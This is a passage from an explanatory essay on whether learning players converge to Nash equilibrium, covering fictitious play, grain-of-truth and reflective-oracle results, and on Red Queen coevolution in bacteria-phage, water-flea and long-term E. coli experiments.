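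Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) emphasise this limit in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Two of them helped prove the original theorem, and they now call its example somewhat unsatisfying. The game is also **degenerate**, meaning that some mixture of k actions leaves the opponent with more than k best responses. For example, columns 1 and 3 are equally good responses to row 1 alone. Almost all games are nondegenerate, because a slight random change in the payoffs breaks such ties.

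In a nondegenerate game, including the slightly altered versions of the ring game, the straight-line rule passes even the strict test if the players slow down as they have less to gain from switching. For those altered versions, the result about approximate equilibria means only that no rule has exactly the set of approximate equilibria as its recurrent points. This doesn't matter to a player who is content to reach one exact equilibrium.

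A more practical problem with the straight-line rule is that players must know the equilibrium before they start. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and every known general method can take exponential time. Because the rule requires players to solve the game first, it does not model how they learn to play it.

Random search is another exception. If two players keep their mixed strategies while both are close to best responses, and otherwise both draw new ones at random, they will eventually reach an approximate equilibrium and stay there. Milionis and his co-authors cite a 2006 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that a random rule can converge almost surely to approximate equilibria even if each player decides alone.

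The players can take a long time to settle. With three actions each and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 mixed strategies per player and 4,356 pairs. With ten actions each, there are about 8.5 billion pairs. The players settle because they stop when they make a lucky draw, and they learn nothing from failed draws about where to look next.

### A conjecture about rules that are easy to follow

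Biggar and his co-authors think the real obstacle is computation. They call a rule locally tractable if the players can work out each step in time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the game. The number of steps is not limited. Their **Impossibility Conjecture** is that if such a rule converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game, all PPAD problems would have efficient solutions, which most computer scientists doubt.

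They can prove this for the straight-line rule. A single step gives the direction of the equilibrium, and checking a line for equilibria is easy, so anyone who could compute the step efficiently could also find the equilibrium efficiently. They also prove a weaker result for any rule with an easily computed score that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. Such a rule would place all PPAD problems in a smaller class called CLS, and few computer scientists believe they all belong there.

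The general conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be hard to settle. Suppose someone claims to have a convergent rule and lets a sceptic ask for its next step from any point. The claimant could answer every question with steps from an old rule that anyone can compute and that cycles in some games. After any feasible number of questions, some convergent rule would still agree with all the answers. So unless PPAD problems are easy, there are games in which a sceptic cannot tell from a feasible number of steps whether the rule behind them converges.

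### Rules that look ahead

None of this prevents convergence in particular kinds of game, and for zero-sum games several rules do bring the players' actual strategies to equilibrium. Milionis and his co-authors list optimistic mirror descent and the extragradient method, among others. (In fictitious play, an older rule in which players respond to each other's past averages, it is the averages that converge.)

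The extragradient method adds a trial step. Both players work out where the ordinary rule would take them, calculate the payoffs there, and then use those payoffs to move from their original probabilities. From 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the trial step with multiplicative weights leads to 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.1875, as before. The payoffs there are −0.125 for rock, 0.3125 for paper and −0.1875 for scissors. Applying these to the original probabilities and rescaling gives about 0.452, 0.339 and 0.210. The product of the three probabilities has risen from 0.03125 to 0.0321, so the players have moved inwards. After four rounds it is 0.0344, compared with 0.0223 under the ordinary rule.

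The ordinary rule spirals outwards because each player responds to the opponent's previous strategy while the opponent is also changing it. The trial step corrects for this. Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the extra step by forecasting the next payoff as twice the latest payoff minus the one before.

A penalty can also stop the cycling. If each player's payoff from an action is reduced by c times the probability that the opponent uses the same action, a draw is worth −c instead of 0. Compared with a draw, a win is then 1 + c better and a loss only 1 − c worse, so the path spirals inwards, as it does for lizards that do worse among their own type. In less symmetrical games, a penalty also moves the equilibrium, as Hardt's penalty moved the video site's predictions, so the players have to remove it gradually or keep adjusting it.

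These methods need conditions that real contests often lack. The players' interests must be exactly opposed, or the game must have some similar special structure, since nobody knows a tractable rule that converges in all games. The players must also take small enough steps and know fairly precisely what every action would have earned, including the ones they didn't use. A trader sees the profits of his own strategy, but has to guess what an untried one would have made once his own orders had moved the price.

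Finally, the guarantees assume that both players use the method. If only one looks ahead and the other follows the ordinary rule, the first player's inward correction roughly cancels the second's outward drift when the steps are small, and the two may keep circling.

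## Players who try to predict each other

The learning rules that circle in rock, paper, scissors react to payoffs without predicting the opponent's next move. A player who reasoned about the opponent might stop circling. The forum essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes a "low road" to a Nash equilibrium, in which people adapt by trial, error and imitation, and a "high road", in which they work out what other rational people will do. In a comment below the essay, its authors accept that failures on the low road are not evidence against the high road.

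### Holmes and Moriarty

In 1935 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that perfect foresight, which many economic theories assumed, contradicts itself. His example came from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, sees his enemy Moriarty at the station, and expects him to follow on a faster train and wait at Dover. So Holmes gets off at an earlier stop. If Moriarty foresees this, he will get off there too. If Holmes foresees that, he will stay on to Dover, and so on. Each man's prediction is correct only if the other doesn't guess it.

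*Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts how Morgenstern and John von Neumann later used the example in their theory of games. They gave Moriarty a score of 100 if both men end up in the same place, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes abroad, and 0 if Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes gets off early with the same probability. Moriarty's expected score is then 40 whether he goes to Dover or gets off early, so knowing Holmes's probabilities doesn't help him.

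A prediction can therefore stay correct even when the players know it, if it gives probabilities. But the two men can calculate these probabilities only if they know the game and trust each other to play it perfectly. Players who start without that knowledge would have to learn to predict each other from what they see.

### Counting the opponent's moves

In 1951, George Brown proposed a simple way for players to predict each other, now called **fictitious play**. Each player assumes the other picks moves at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from how often the other has made each move so far, and plays the best response to that estimate.

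Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Each of them turns a coin to heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Each starts with a slight hunch that the other favours heads, which we can write as a tally of 1.5 heads to 1 tails. Ann therefore plays heads to match, and Bob plays tails to differ. Bob wins, and Ann's tally of his moves is now 1.5 to 2, so she switches to tails. She wins the next two rounds before Bob's tally tells him to switch as well:

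| Rounds | Ann | Bob | Winner | Ann's tally of Bob (heads, tails) | Bob's tally of Ann (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | Bob | 1.5, 2 | 2.5, 1 |
| 2–3 | tails | tails | Ann | 1.5, 4 | 2.5, 3 |
| 4–6 | tails | heads | Bob | 4.5, 4 | 2.5, 6 |
| 7–10 | heads | heads | Ann | 8.5, 4 | 6.5, 6 |
| 11–15 | heads | tails | Bob | 8.5, 9 | 11.5, 6 |
| 16–21 | tails | tails | Ann | 8.5, 15 | 11.5, 12 |

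Each run is one round longer than the last. After 990 rounds, Ann has played heads exactly half the time and Bob 52%, so their frequencies are approaching the equilibrium. But in the last 44 rounds, they both played heads every time. Bob lost all 44, and before each one he estimated a 47% to 50% chance that Ann would play heads.

Bob's reasoning would be sound if Ann were a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. A **Bayesian** learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and after each observation raises the probabilities of the hypotheses that predicted it well. If Ann were such a coin, the proportions in Bob's tally would be exactly the right Bayesian forecast for someone who started with his hunch. But Ann is responding to Bob. He has mistaken a responding environment for a fixed one, and more data can't correct him because he gave every other possibility a probability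 of zero. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, note that such players almost never forecast each other well, because each expects a random move when the other is certain to play one particular side.

If Ann knew Bob's rule, she could keep the same tally, predict his next move and win every round. Her moves would then be about half heads and half tails, so Bob would have won about half the rounds against those moves by always playing heads. Fictitious play therefore cannot guarantee vanishing regret, although multiplicative weights can with small steps and random choices.

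### Shapley's game

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a three-by-three game, not zero-sum, in which they don't. With the moves relabelled, one version of it is rock, paper, scissors in which a bank pays the winner one coin, and losses and draws are worth zero. The equilibrium is still for each player to choose each move one third of the time, but a move now earns money only by winning, so the best response is whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move.

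Suppose Ann starts with rock and Bob with paper, and each keeps the current move when another is equally good. Bob wins the first round. Ann switches to scissors and wins two rounds. Bob has now seen more scissors than rock, so he switches to rock and wins the four rounds it takes for his rocks to outnumber his three papers. Ann then switches to paper and wins seven. The next five runs last 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds, as the players go through all six combinations in which somebody wins.

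In matching pennies, each run was only one round longer than the last, so a single run became a negligible part of the history. Here, each run eventually becomes about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest complete run always makes up nearly a third of the history and the frequencies can't settle. After 184 rounds, 63% of Ann's moves have been scissors. After 427 rounds, 61% have been paper, and after 956 rounds, 60% have been rock.

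The players benefit from this. They never draw, so one of them collects a coin every round, and in the long run each wins between about 40% and 60% of the rounds. In equilibrium, each would win only a third. If both had started with rock, they would have made the same move in every round. The frequency of each move would then have converged to one third, but neither player would ever have earned anything.

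### A grain of truth

Fictitious players can't learn to predict each other because they are certain of something false. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players with more open minds, in a game that repeats for ever. These players know their own payoffs and see every past move. Each has a prior over strategies for the whole game, including strategies that respond to her own moves, and always does what is optimal given her current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other and eventually play much as they would in an approximate equilibrium, provided that everyone's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others really use. This weight is the **grain of truth**, and it can be as small as you like. (A slightly weaker condition is enough, which is that nobody gives zero probability to an event that has a real chance of happening.)

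A short calculation shows why a small grain of truth is enough. Suppose Ann gives Bob's true strategy a prior probability of w. Her forecast averages over all her hypotheses, so the probability she gives to any sequence of his moves is at least w times its true probability. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, her total score can never fall more than ln(1/w) behind that of someone who knew his strategy. For w = 1/1,000, this is about 6.9. In a game with two moves, a forecast that is off by 0.1 or more puts her at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 further behind on average. She can therefore expect to make at most about 345 such forecasts, even though the game never ends.

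Once Ann's forecasts of Bob are nearly right, her best response to them is nearly a best response to how Bob plays. If Bob's forecasts of Ann are also nearly right, the two are close to equilibrium, at least along the path that play takes. Each may still be wrong about how the other would have reacted to moves that neither made.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. Strategies with no chosen round, which defect only if the other player does, are also included. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, her best reply is also one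 of them. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. Both outcomes are equilibria, so convergence doesn't guarantee the better one.

If the players also consider tit-for-tat, the example breaks down, because the best reply is no longer on the list.

### Why the truth tends to fall outside

*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes Kalai and Lehrer's conditions as generous, but John Nachbar argued in 1997 that players would find them very hard to meet. Ann's list of strategies Bob might use has to include the one he does use, but Bob's strategy is a best response to his own list of strategies Ann might use. A best response to a long list of strategies is usually more complicated than any strategy on the list. In fictitious play, for example, each player considers every fixed bias the other might have toward heads or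 tails, but responds with ever longer runs of heads and tails, which no fixed bias would produce.

A richer list doesn't solve the problem by itself. In matching pennies, Ann always has an optimal strategy with no randomness, a rule that turns the moves so far into heads or tails. Suppose she uses it, and her list includes a strategy in which Bob works out her next move and plays the opposite. She would lose every round against this strategy. But since she gave it some weight, she would also learn to predict it and start winning. Both can't be true, so the strategy can't be on her list. Yet it is hardly more complicated than her own rule, which has to be on Bob's list if he is to have a grain of truth. Nachbar concludes, roughly, that two players' lists can't be equally rich and also contain the strategies the players actually use.

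Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion without assuming anything about the players' priors, or even that they are Bayesian. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. If both play heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both play tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these treats.

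Suppose for now that Ann and Bob care only about the next round. If Bob predicts that Ann is sure to play heads, he plays tails. But if Ann predicts that, she doesn't play heads. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same. Say that Bob values the Coke at 2 and the chips at 1, and that buying Ann the ice cream costs him 3 and the milk shake 2. Then he is indifferent only if he expects Ann to play heads with probability exactly 3/8.

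After ten rounds there are 4^10 possible histories, or about a million. Bob's forecast of Ann's play can depend on the history but not on his own tastes, because Ann doesn't know them. A given learning rule can therefore produce at most about a million different forecasts. The forecast that would make Bob indifferent between his actions depends on his tastes and could lie anywhere in an interval, so the probability that one of the rule's forecasts equals it exactly is zero.

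James Jordan had made this argument for short-sighted players in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future but discount it. They start with a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria use every action, and change the payoffs once, before play begins, by small random amounts. If both players learned to predict each other, there would have to be a long stretch in which both chose at random every round. Each would have to be exactly indifferent between playing heads for that whole stretch and playing tails for all of it, which is true for almost no payoffs. So with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

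Rational expectations don't help either. Ann may forecast that Bob will play heads with 40% probability, and this may be correct on average across all the people with different tastes she could have met. But almost all of them will play heads or tails for certain, so her forecast is wrong about almost any Bob she faces.

The theorem leaves open whether the frequencies of play approach an equilibrium, as they do in fictitious play. It also assumes that players always take the better option, however small the advantage. It does not cover players who toss a coin whenever two options are nearly equal, and most people are probably more like that.

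### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and his co-authors wanted to build a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. Prediction by simulation doesn't work here, because if Ann's program runs Bob's program to see what he will do, and Bob's program runs Ann's, neither ever finishes. The researchers therefore give every program access to a **reflective oracle**, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if that program consults the oracle too.

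Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. A definite yes or no would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. Holmes and Moriarty escape their regress in the same way. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had earlier used a fixed-point argument to prove that such oracles exist.

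The class consists of all strategies that a program can carry out using random bits and the oracle, so it includes every strategy an ordinary computer could follow. It also includes optimal replies to beliefs about the whole class, because a program can use the oracle to find which of two actions is worth more. If they are worth the same, the oracle's answer may be random, which avoids Nachbar's contradiction. Deterministic optimal strategies still exist, but they are typically not in the class, so no player's prior has to include an opponent who outguesses them.

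Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the earlier paper did not prove this, and they prove it. They also drop the earlier paper's requirement that the players know the others are Bayesian.

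This result is compatible with Foster and Young's theorem, which allows exceptions among the payoffs if a random draw has probability 0 of picking one. Wyeth and his co-authors assume payoffs that a computer can calculate. These are so rare among the real numbers that a random draw from a continuous range has probability 0 of picking one.

### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to discover what game they are playing. Leike and his co-authors describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules. Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Bob always plays heads, so she wins two thirds of the rounds. Either of them could win every round by changing strategy. But each believes that departing from the current pattern will very probably lead to zero reward forever, so neither tries it or learns that the belief is false. Their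 priors include the truth, but they are stuck for the same reason as the gambler who gave up on the better slot machine after one pull.

Thompson sampling solves this problem. Each player picks one of her hypotheses at random, with the probability she currently gives it, rather than averaging over all of them. She acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, then picks again. She picks a hypothesis she considers 1% likely about once in every hundred picks, which is often enough to test it. Leike and his co-authors proved that if all players do this, then in any game a computer could run, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1, for every positive ε.

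The theorem compares each player with the best that anyone could do from her present position, however she got there. A player who has fallen into a trap and can never earn anything again therefore counts as playing optimally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a guarantee that takes past losses into account. It shows that the average regret of Thompson sampling goes to zero if players can recover from their mistakes.

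All the players also have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another, so the players are partly coordinated before the first move. The rational expectations hypothesis made a similar assumption about farmers. No real computer can contain such an oracle. A program can approximate it with answers that eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have.

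Learning may also take a very long time. A commonly used prior gives a strategy a weight of 2^(−n) if the shortest program for it has n bits. If Bob's strategy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the calculation that earlier allowed 345 bad forecasts now allows about 350,000. A Bob who keeps inventing new tricks generally takes more bits to describe than one who repeats a few old ones, so the guarantee is weaker against him.

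## Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

Bacteria adapt to viruses through natural selection, without beliefs about them or any ability to predict what they will do next. When a virus spreads through a culture, the survivors are the few cells whose mutations happen to keep it out. Their descendants repopulate the culture, and the virus can then spread only through mutants that get past the new defence. Viruses therefore also adapt through selection, and each side is part of the other's environment.

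Such a contest could keep improving the bacteria's defences, or the defences could cycle, as the colours of side-blotched lizards do. Microbiologists can tell which is happening more easily than economists or lizard researchers can, because they can freeze earlier bacteria and viruses and compare them with later ones.

### The Red Queen

The University of Chicago biologist Leigh Van Valen addressed this question in 1973, before most of these experiments, when he published what he called a new evolutionary law. According to *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, in the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, he collected the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms from the fossil record and argued that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods. The rates differed between groups with different ways of life, but among groups with similar ways of life, a group's risk of extinction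 did not depend on how long it had already existed.

Suppose a tenth of the genera in a group of clams die out every million years. A genus that has lasted 50 million years then faces the same 10% risk as one that appeared recently. About 35% of the genera survive ten million years, and about 35% of those survive ten million more.

In a fixed environment, a lineage that natural selection had been improving for 50 million years should be less likely to go extinct than a new one. Van Valen argued that older lineages are no safer because a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are improving too. One species' gain is a loss to its competitors, prey or parasites, so on average species don't get safer. He called this the **Red Queen hypothesis**, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she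 is.

Supporters of the rival court jester hypothesis think that physical changes, such as shifts in climate, drive large-scale evolution and extinction. The environment would then mostly drift rather than respond to the species in it. Van Valen's data can't settle this, because the extinction risk would also be constant if the climate killed a tenth of the clam genera every million years, regardless of their age. Both views could be partly right, with enemies mattering most from year to year and climate over millions of years.

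Fossils also can't show whether an ancient clam would have beaten its descendants. For that, someone would have to bring the two together.

### Past, present and future viruses

Bacteria and viruses can survive freezing, so a researcher can freeze a sample of a culture every two weeks and later expose bacteria from one date to viruses from another. Biologists call this a **time-shift experiment**. It tests bacteria against earlier viruses, which their ancestors encountered, and later viruses, which have adapted to their descendants.

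In an **arms race**, new defences add to the old ones. The share of bacteria that resist the virus might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Virus from week 2 | Virus from week 4 | Virus from week 6 | Virus from week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria from week 2 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Bacteria from week 4 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Bacteria from week 6 | 98% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
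| Bacteria from week 8 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 50% |

Under **fluctuating selection**, old defences go out of use and come back. With a cycle of eight weeks, the results might be:

| | Virus from week 2 | Virus from week 4 | Virus from week 6 | Virus from week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria from week 2 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Bacteria from week 4 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Bacteria from week 6 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
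| Bacteria from week 8 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

In both tables, at every date, half the bacteria resist the virus from their own time. Someone who watched only the living cultures would see no progress in either case.

The difference appears in the columns, where the virus stays the same and the bacteria change. Each column is an **external yardstick**, a test that stays fixed while the contestants evolve. Against the virus from week 2, resistance in the arms race rises from 50% to 100%. In the cycle it rises to 90% and then falls to 10%, because by week 8 the bacteria have lost the defence that worked in week 4.

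Samples have to be taken far enough apart in time to distinguish fluctuating selection from steady escalation. For bacteria and viruses no more than two weeks apart, the two tables are identical. In both, bacteria resist the previous virus 90% of the time and the next one 10% of the time. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, a review of mathematical models of such contests, warns that, for this reason, fluctuating selection can look like steady escalation over short periods.

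Many biologists use "Red Queen dynamics" only for the cycling kind, but Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues apply the name "Red Queen" to both kinds. Their usage fits Van Valen's idea better, because in both kinds the contestants keep changing while their average success stays the same.

### An arms race that slowed down

Early laboratory contests between bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, ended quickly. Most used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and various phages. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these contests lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where one cycle is a new defence followed by a virus that overcomes it. They stopped when a bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect. The bacteria usually defended themselves by changing the surface molecule that the phage attached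 to. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that such contests were lopsided because the bacteria had more ways to change or lose that molecule than the phage had to adapt to the change.

Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage called Φ2 for hundreds of bacterial generations, regularly moving part of each culture to fresh medium. The two kept adapting to each other. Over time, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria, as in the first table. The replicate cultures also evolved differently from one another, although they all started with genetically identical bacteria and identical phage.

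Later experiments with the same pair at first agreed. But Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, found that the arms race slowed. They combined infection tests with sequences of the gene for the phage's tail fibre, which helps determine which bacteria it can infect. Resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values. Fluctuating selection had been present all along, and it became more important as the arms race faded. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025), a review of such experiments, reports that the study that showed this shift lasted sixty rounds.

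*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* points to evidence that running out of useful mutations did not cause the levelling off. Some of the populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage in the tests, and some contained phages that could infect every bacterium, but these types did not take over. Hall and his co-authors attribute this to the disadvantage of being a generalist, since a cell that resists many phages tends to grow more slowly.

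A defence that slows growth can turn an arms race into a cycle. Suppose a defence against an old phage slows growth enough that cells without it increase by 2% relative to cells with it every generation. The defence is worth having while the old phage is around, but once newer phages have replaced that phage, the defence only slows growth. If 1% of the cells lack the defence then, they make up about 7% of the population after 100 generations and 79% after 300. A phage like the old one can now spread again, which makes the defence useful again.

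This requires the defence to return. In the replicator equation, a type whose share has reached zero never reappears, but real bacteria can regain a lost defence by mutation, or a few cells may have kept it.

If fluctuation arises because resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness, it should start sooner where resistance reduces fitness more. This seems to happen in soil, where food is scarcer than in laboratory medium and resistance reduces fitness more. There, the same bacterium and phage fluctuated from the early stages. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, varied the food supply directly and found that more nutrients shifted coevolution from fluctuation towards an arms race. Whether improvements accumulate can therefore depend on the food supply, even with the same two organisms.

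Hall and colleagues suggest that arms races may generally give way to fluctuation, because biologists have found trade-offs of this sort in many other species. This is plausible, but most of the detailed evidence for the shift comes from a single bacterium and a single phage. Other pairs may not evolve together for long enough to reach it. In *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community*, researchers tested several pairs, and only one bacterium, *Ochrobactrum*, coexisted with its phage. When it grew without other bacterial species, 54% of the sampled bacteria resisted the original phage by week two. In a mixed community, the researchers found resistance only in week six, in about 4% of the sample, which was too little to count as coevolution. Resistance may be harder to maintain among competitors if it weakens the bacteria in other ways.

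Even without competitors, this contest was one-sided. The phage became steadily more infective, while the bacteria's average resistance dropped in week four and by week six had only returned to its week-two level. Bacteria from every date resisted the original phage best and the later phages worst. Mutual adaptation is therefore not enough to produce an arms race, because one side may adapt better than the other.

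### Parasites from pond mud

Researchers rarely freeze samples of wild populations, but the mud in some ponds preserves both hosts and parasites. Water fleas, tiny crustaceans, produce eggs that can lie dormant in the mud. One of their parasites, the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, castrates its host and multiplies inside it, and its spores escape only when the dead host decays. *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring at the host species* notes that spores in lake sediment can stay infective for decades. The mud builds up in layers, so each layer holds hosts and parasites from about the same few years.

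In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and her co-authors hatched water fleas from different sediment layers of a Belgian pond and exposed them to parasite spores from the same layer, an older one and a newer one. On average, the parasites infected hosts from their own time more often than hosts from the past or future. This fits fluctuating selection, in which the parasite adapts to the host types that are common now and becomes less able to infect those that used to be common. If defences had accumulated instead, the parasites should have done best against hosts from the older layer, which would have had the fewest. The parasite adapted to changes in its host within a few years, but its overall infectivity changed little.

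However, the parasite's virulence, the harm it did to the hosts it infected, rose steadily from the layer in which it first appeared. One trait in a contest can therefore cycle while another changes in a single direction, and a biologist who measured only infection rates would have missed this.

Phages on horse chestnut leaves behaved somewhat like the water fleas' parasite. The 2025 review describes how a researcher collected phages from eight trees every month for half a year. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that the phages were most infective to bacteria from the recent past and less infective to those from four months earlier. The pond and the trees were open to migration and weather, which could have contributed to the changes, as hot spells did for the lizards. The laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but they give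 the organisms unusually rich food, which favours arms races.

### A host that stays the same

Time-shift experiments show that hosts and parasites both change, but they don't show how much of a parasite's evolution is a response to the host. A phage would evolve even if the bacteria never changed, at least for a while, as it became better at infecting them.

In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Steve Paterson and colleagues (2010) let *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 evolve together in some cultures, while in others the phage evolved against bacteria whose genes the researchers kept constant. The phage's genes changed far faster when the bacteria could evolve too. Replicate phage populations also diverged much more from one another, and how much they diverged was related to the range of bacteria they could infect. The genes that changed fastest were among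 those involved in infection, which makes it unlikely that the phages were just accumulating random mutations.

*Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* found a similar gap with a different phage and *E. coli*. The phage's genes changed 3.4 times as fast throughout the experiment when the host coevolved as when it did not, and without a coevolving host the change seemed to slow down after about 94 generations. Phages from generation 163 were better than the phages they had replaced only at infecting the bacteria that surrounded them at the time. They were no fitter on bacteria from generation 54, so they would not have spread if the bacteria had stopped evolving then.

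A host's response can also help a virus gain a new ability. The phage lambda normally enters *E. coli* by attaching to one surface protein, but it can evolve to use a second, OmpF. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* examined six phages that carried some of the mutations leading to this ability. When competing with the original phage, four had a larger advantage on bacteria that had evolved defences than on the original bacteria. Of the other two, one did relatively better on the original bacteria and one did about equally well on both.

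Three of the four phages grew more slowly on the evolved bacteria, but their advantage over the original phage was larger there because the original did even worse. By making infection harder, the bacteria's defences strengthened selection for mutations that led to a new kind of attachment. For the bacteria, this is an innovating environment. A list of the defences that worked against the first kind of attachment would not have covered the second.

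### Twelve flasks without an enemy

Unlike the populations in these experiments, a population can keep improving without adapting to a changing opponent or environment. The best evidence for this is Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*.

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of bacteria from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, then run out of food and wait for the next transfer. The temperature, medium and schedule stay the same, and there are no viruses. At this rate, 60,000 generations take about 25 years. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can test the evolved bacteria against the ancestor.

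To measure **fitness**, researchers mix evolved bacteria with their ancestor in a flask and divide the growth rate of the evolved bacteria by that of the ancestor. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked whether fitness was approaching a limit. They fitted two curves to the average fitness w over the first 50,000 generations, both of which rise ever more slowly with the number of generations t:

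with a limit: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)
without a limit: w = (1 + 0.00515 t)^0.095

The first curve can never go above 1.7007. On the second, fitness eventually rises by about 24% each time the number of generations grows tenfold, and it does so for ever. The two are close together for a long time:

| Generation | With a limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
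| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The curve without a limit fitted much better. It also predicted the later generations accurately when Wiser and his co-authors used only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, while the curve with a limit always predicted too little improvement.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 new generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). Because they expected very small changes, the researchers ran more than 1,100 competitions, using nine of the populations. To make the measurements more precise, they used bacteria from generation 40,000 of one population as the opponent instead of the ancestor. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a limit predicted a gain of 1.3% and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%. Average fitness rose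 in all nine populations in both halves of the period.

So a process whose steps keep shrinking isn't necessarily converging. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... also grows ever more slowly, but it eventually exceeds any number. An observer who saw fitness rise by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by about 2% in a later 10,000 could easily have concluded that the bacteria had nearly finished improving.

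The experiment can't establish that adaptation has no limit. Wiser and his co-authors compared two simple curves, one with a limit and one without, and another curve with a higher limit might fit the data so far just as well. Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue indefinitely, or at least for a long time. A formula without a limit isn't absurd, though, because its curve rises so slowly that even millions of generations from now, the predicted growth rates would be ones that some bacteria already reach under ideal conditions.

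The shape of the curve is also weak evidence about its cause. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) used data from 50,000 generations of the same experiment to test models of how mutations interact. The slowing rise in fitness alone did little to distinguish the models, and was compatible even with those in which the benefit of one mutation does not directly depend on the others. Since a slowing curve reveals so little about how the bacteria's own mutations combine, it is unlikely to show whether an opponent is involved.

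The populations also differed from one another, despite identical conditions. At 60,000 generations, a typical pair of the nine differed in fitness by several per cent. The three fittest had all evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original rate. The least fit population also gained the least after generation 40,000, although it should have had the most room to improve. It seems to have reached a combination of genes that few available mutations could improve. Even the other five, more ordinary populations differed by 1% to 2%.

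### How constant the flasks are

Lenski's team keeps the conditions it imposes constant, but the bacteria still change part of their own environment. They release waste products that other cells can use, and they compete with mutants whose success may depend on how common those mutants are. In one population, two types coexisted for a time because of such an interaction. The team keeps these effects small by supplying little glucose, so that there are few cells and little waste.

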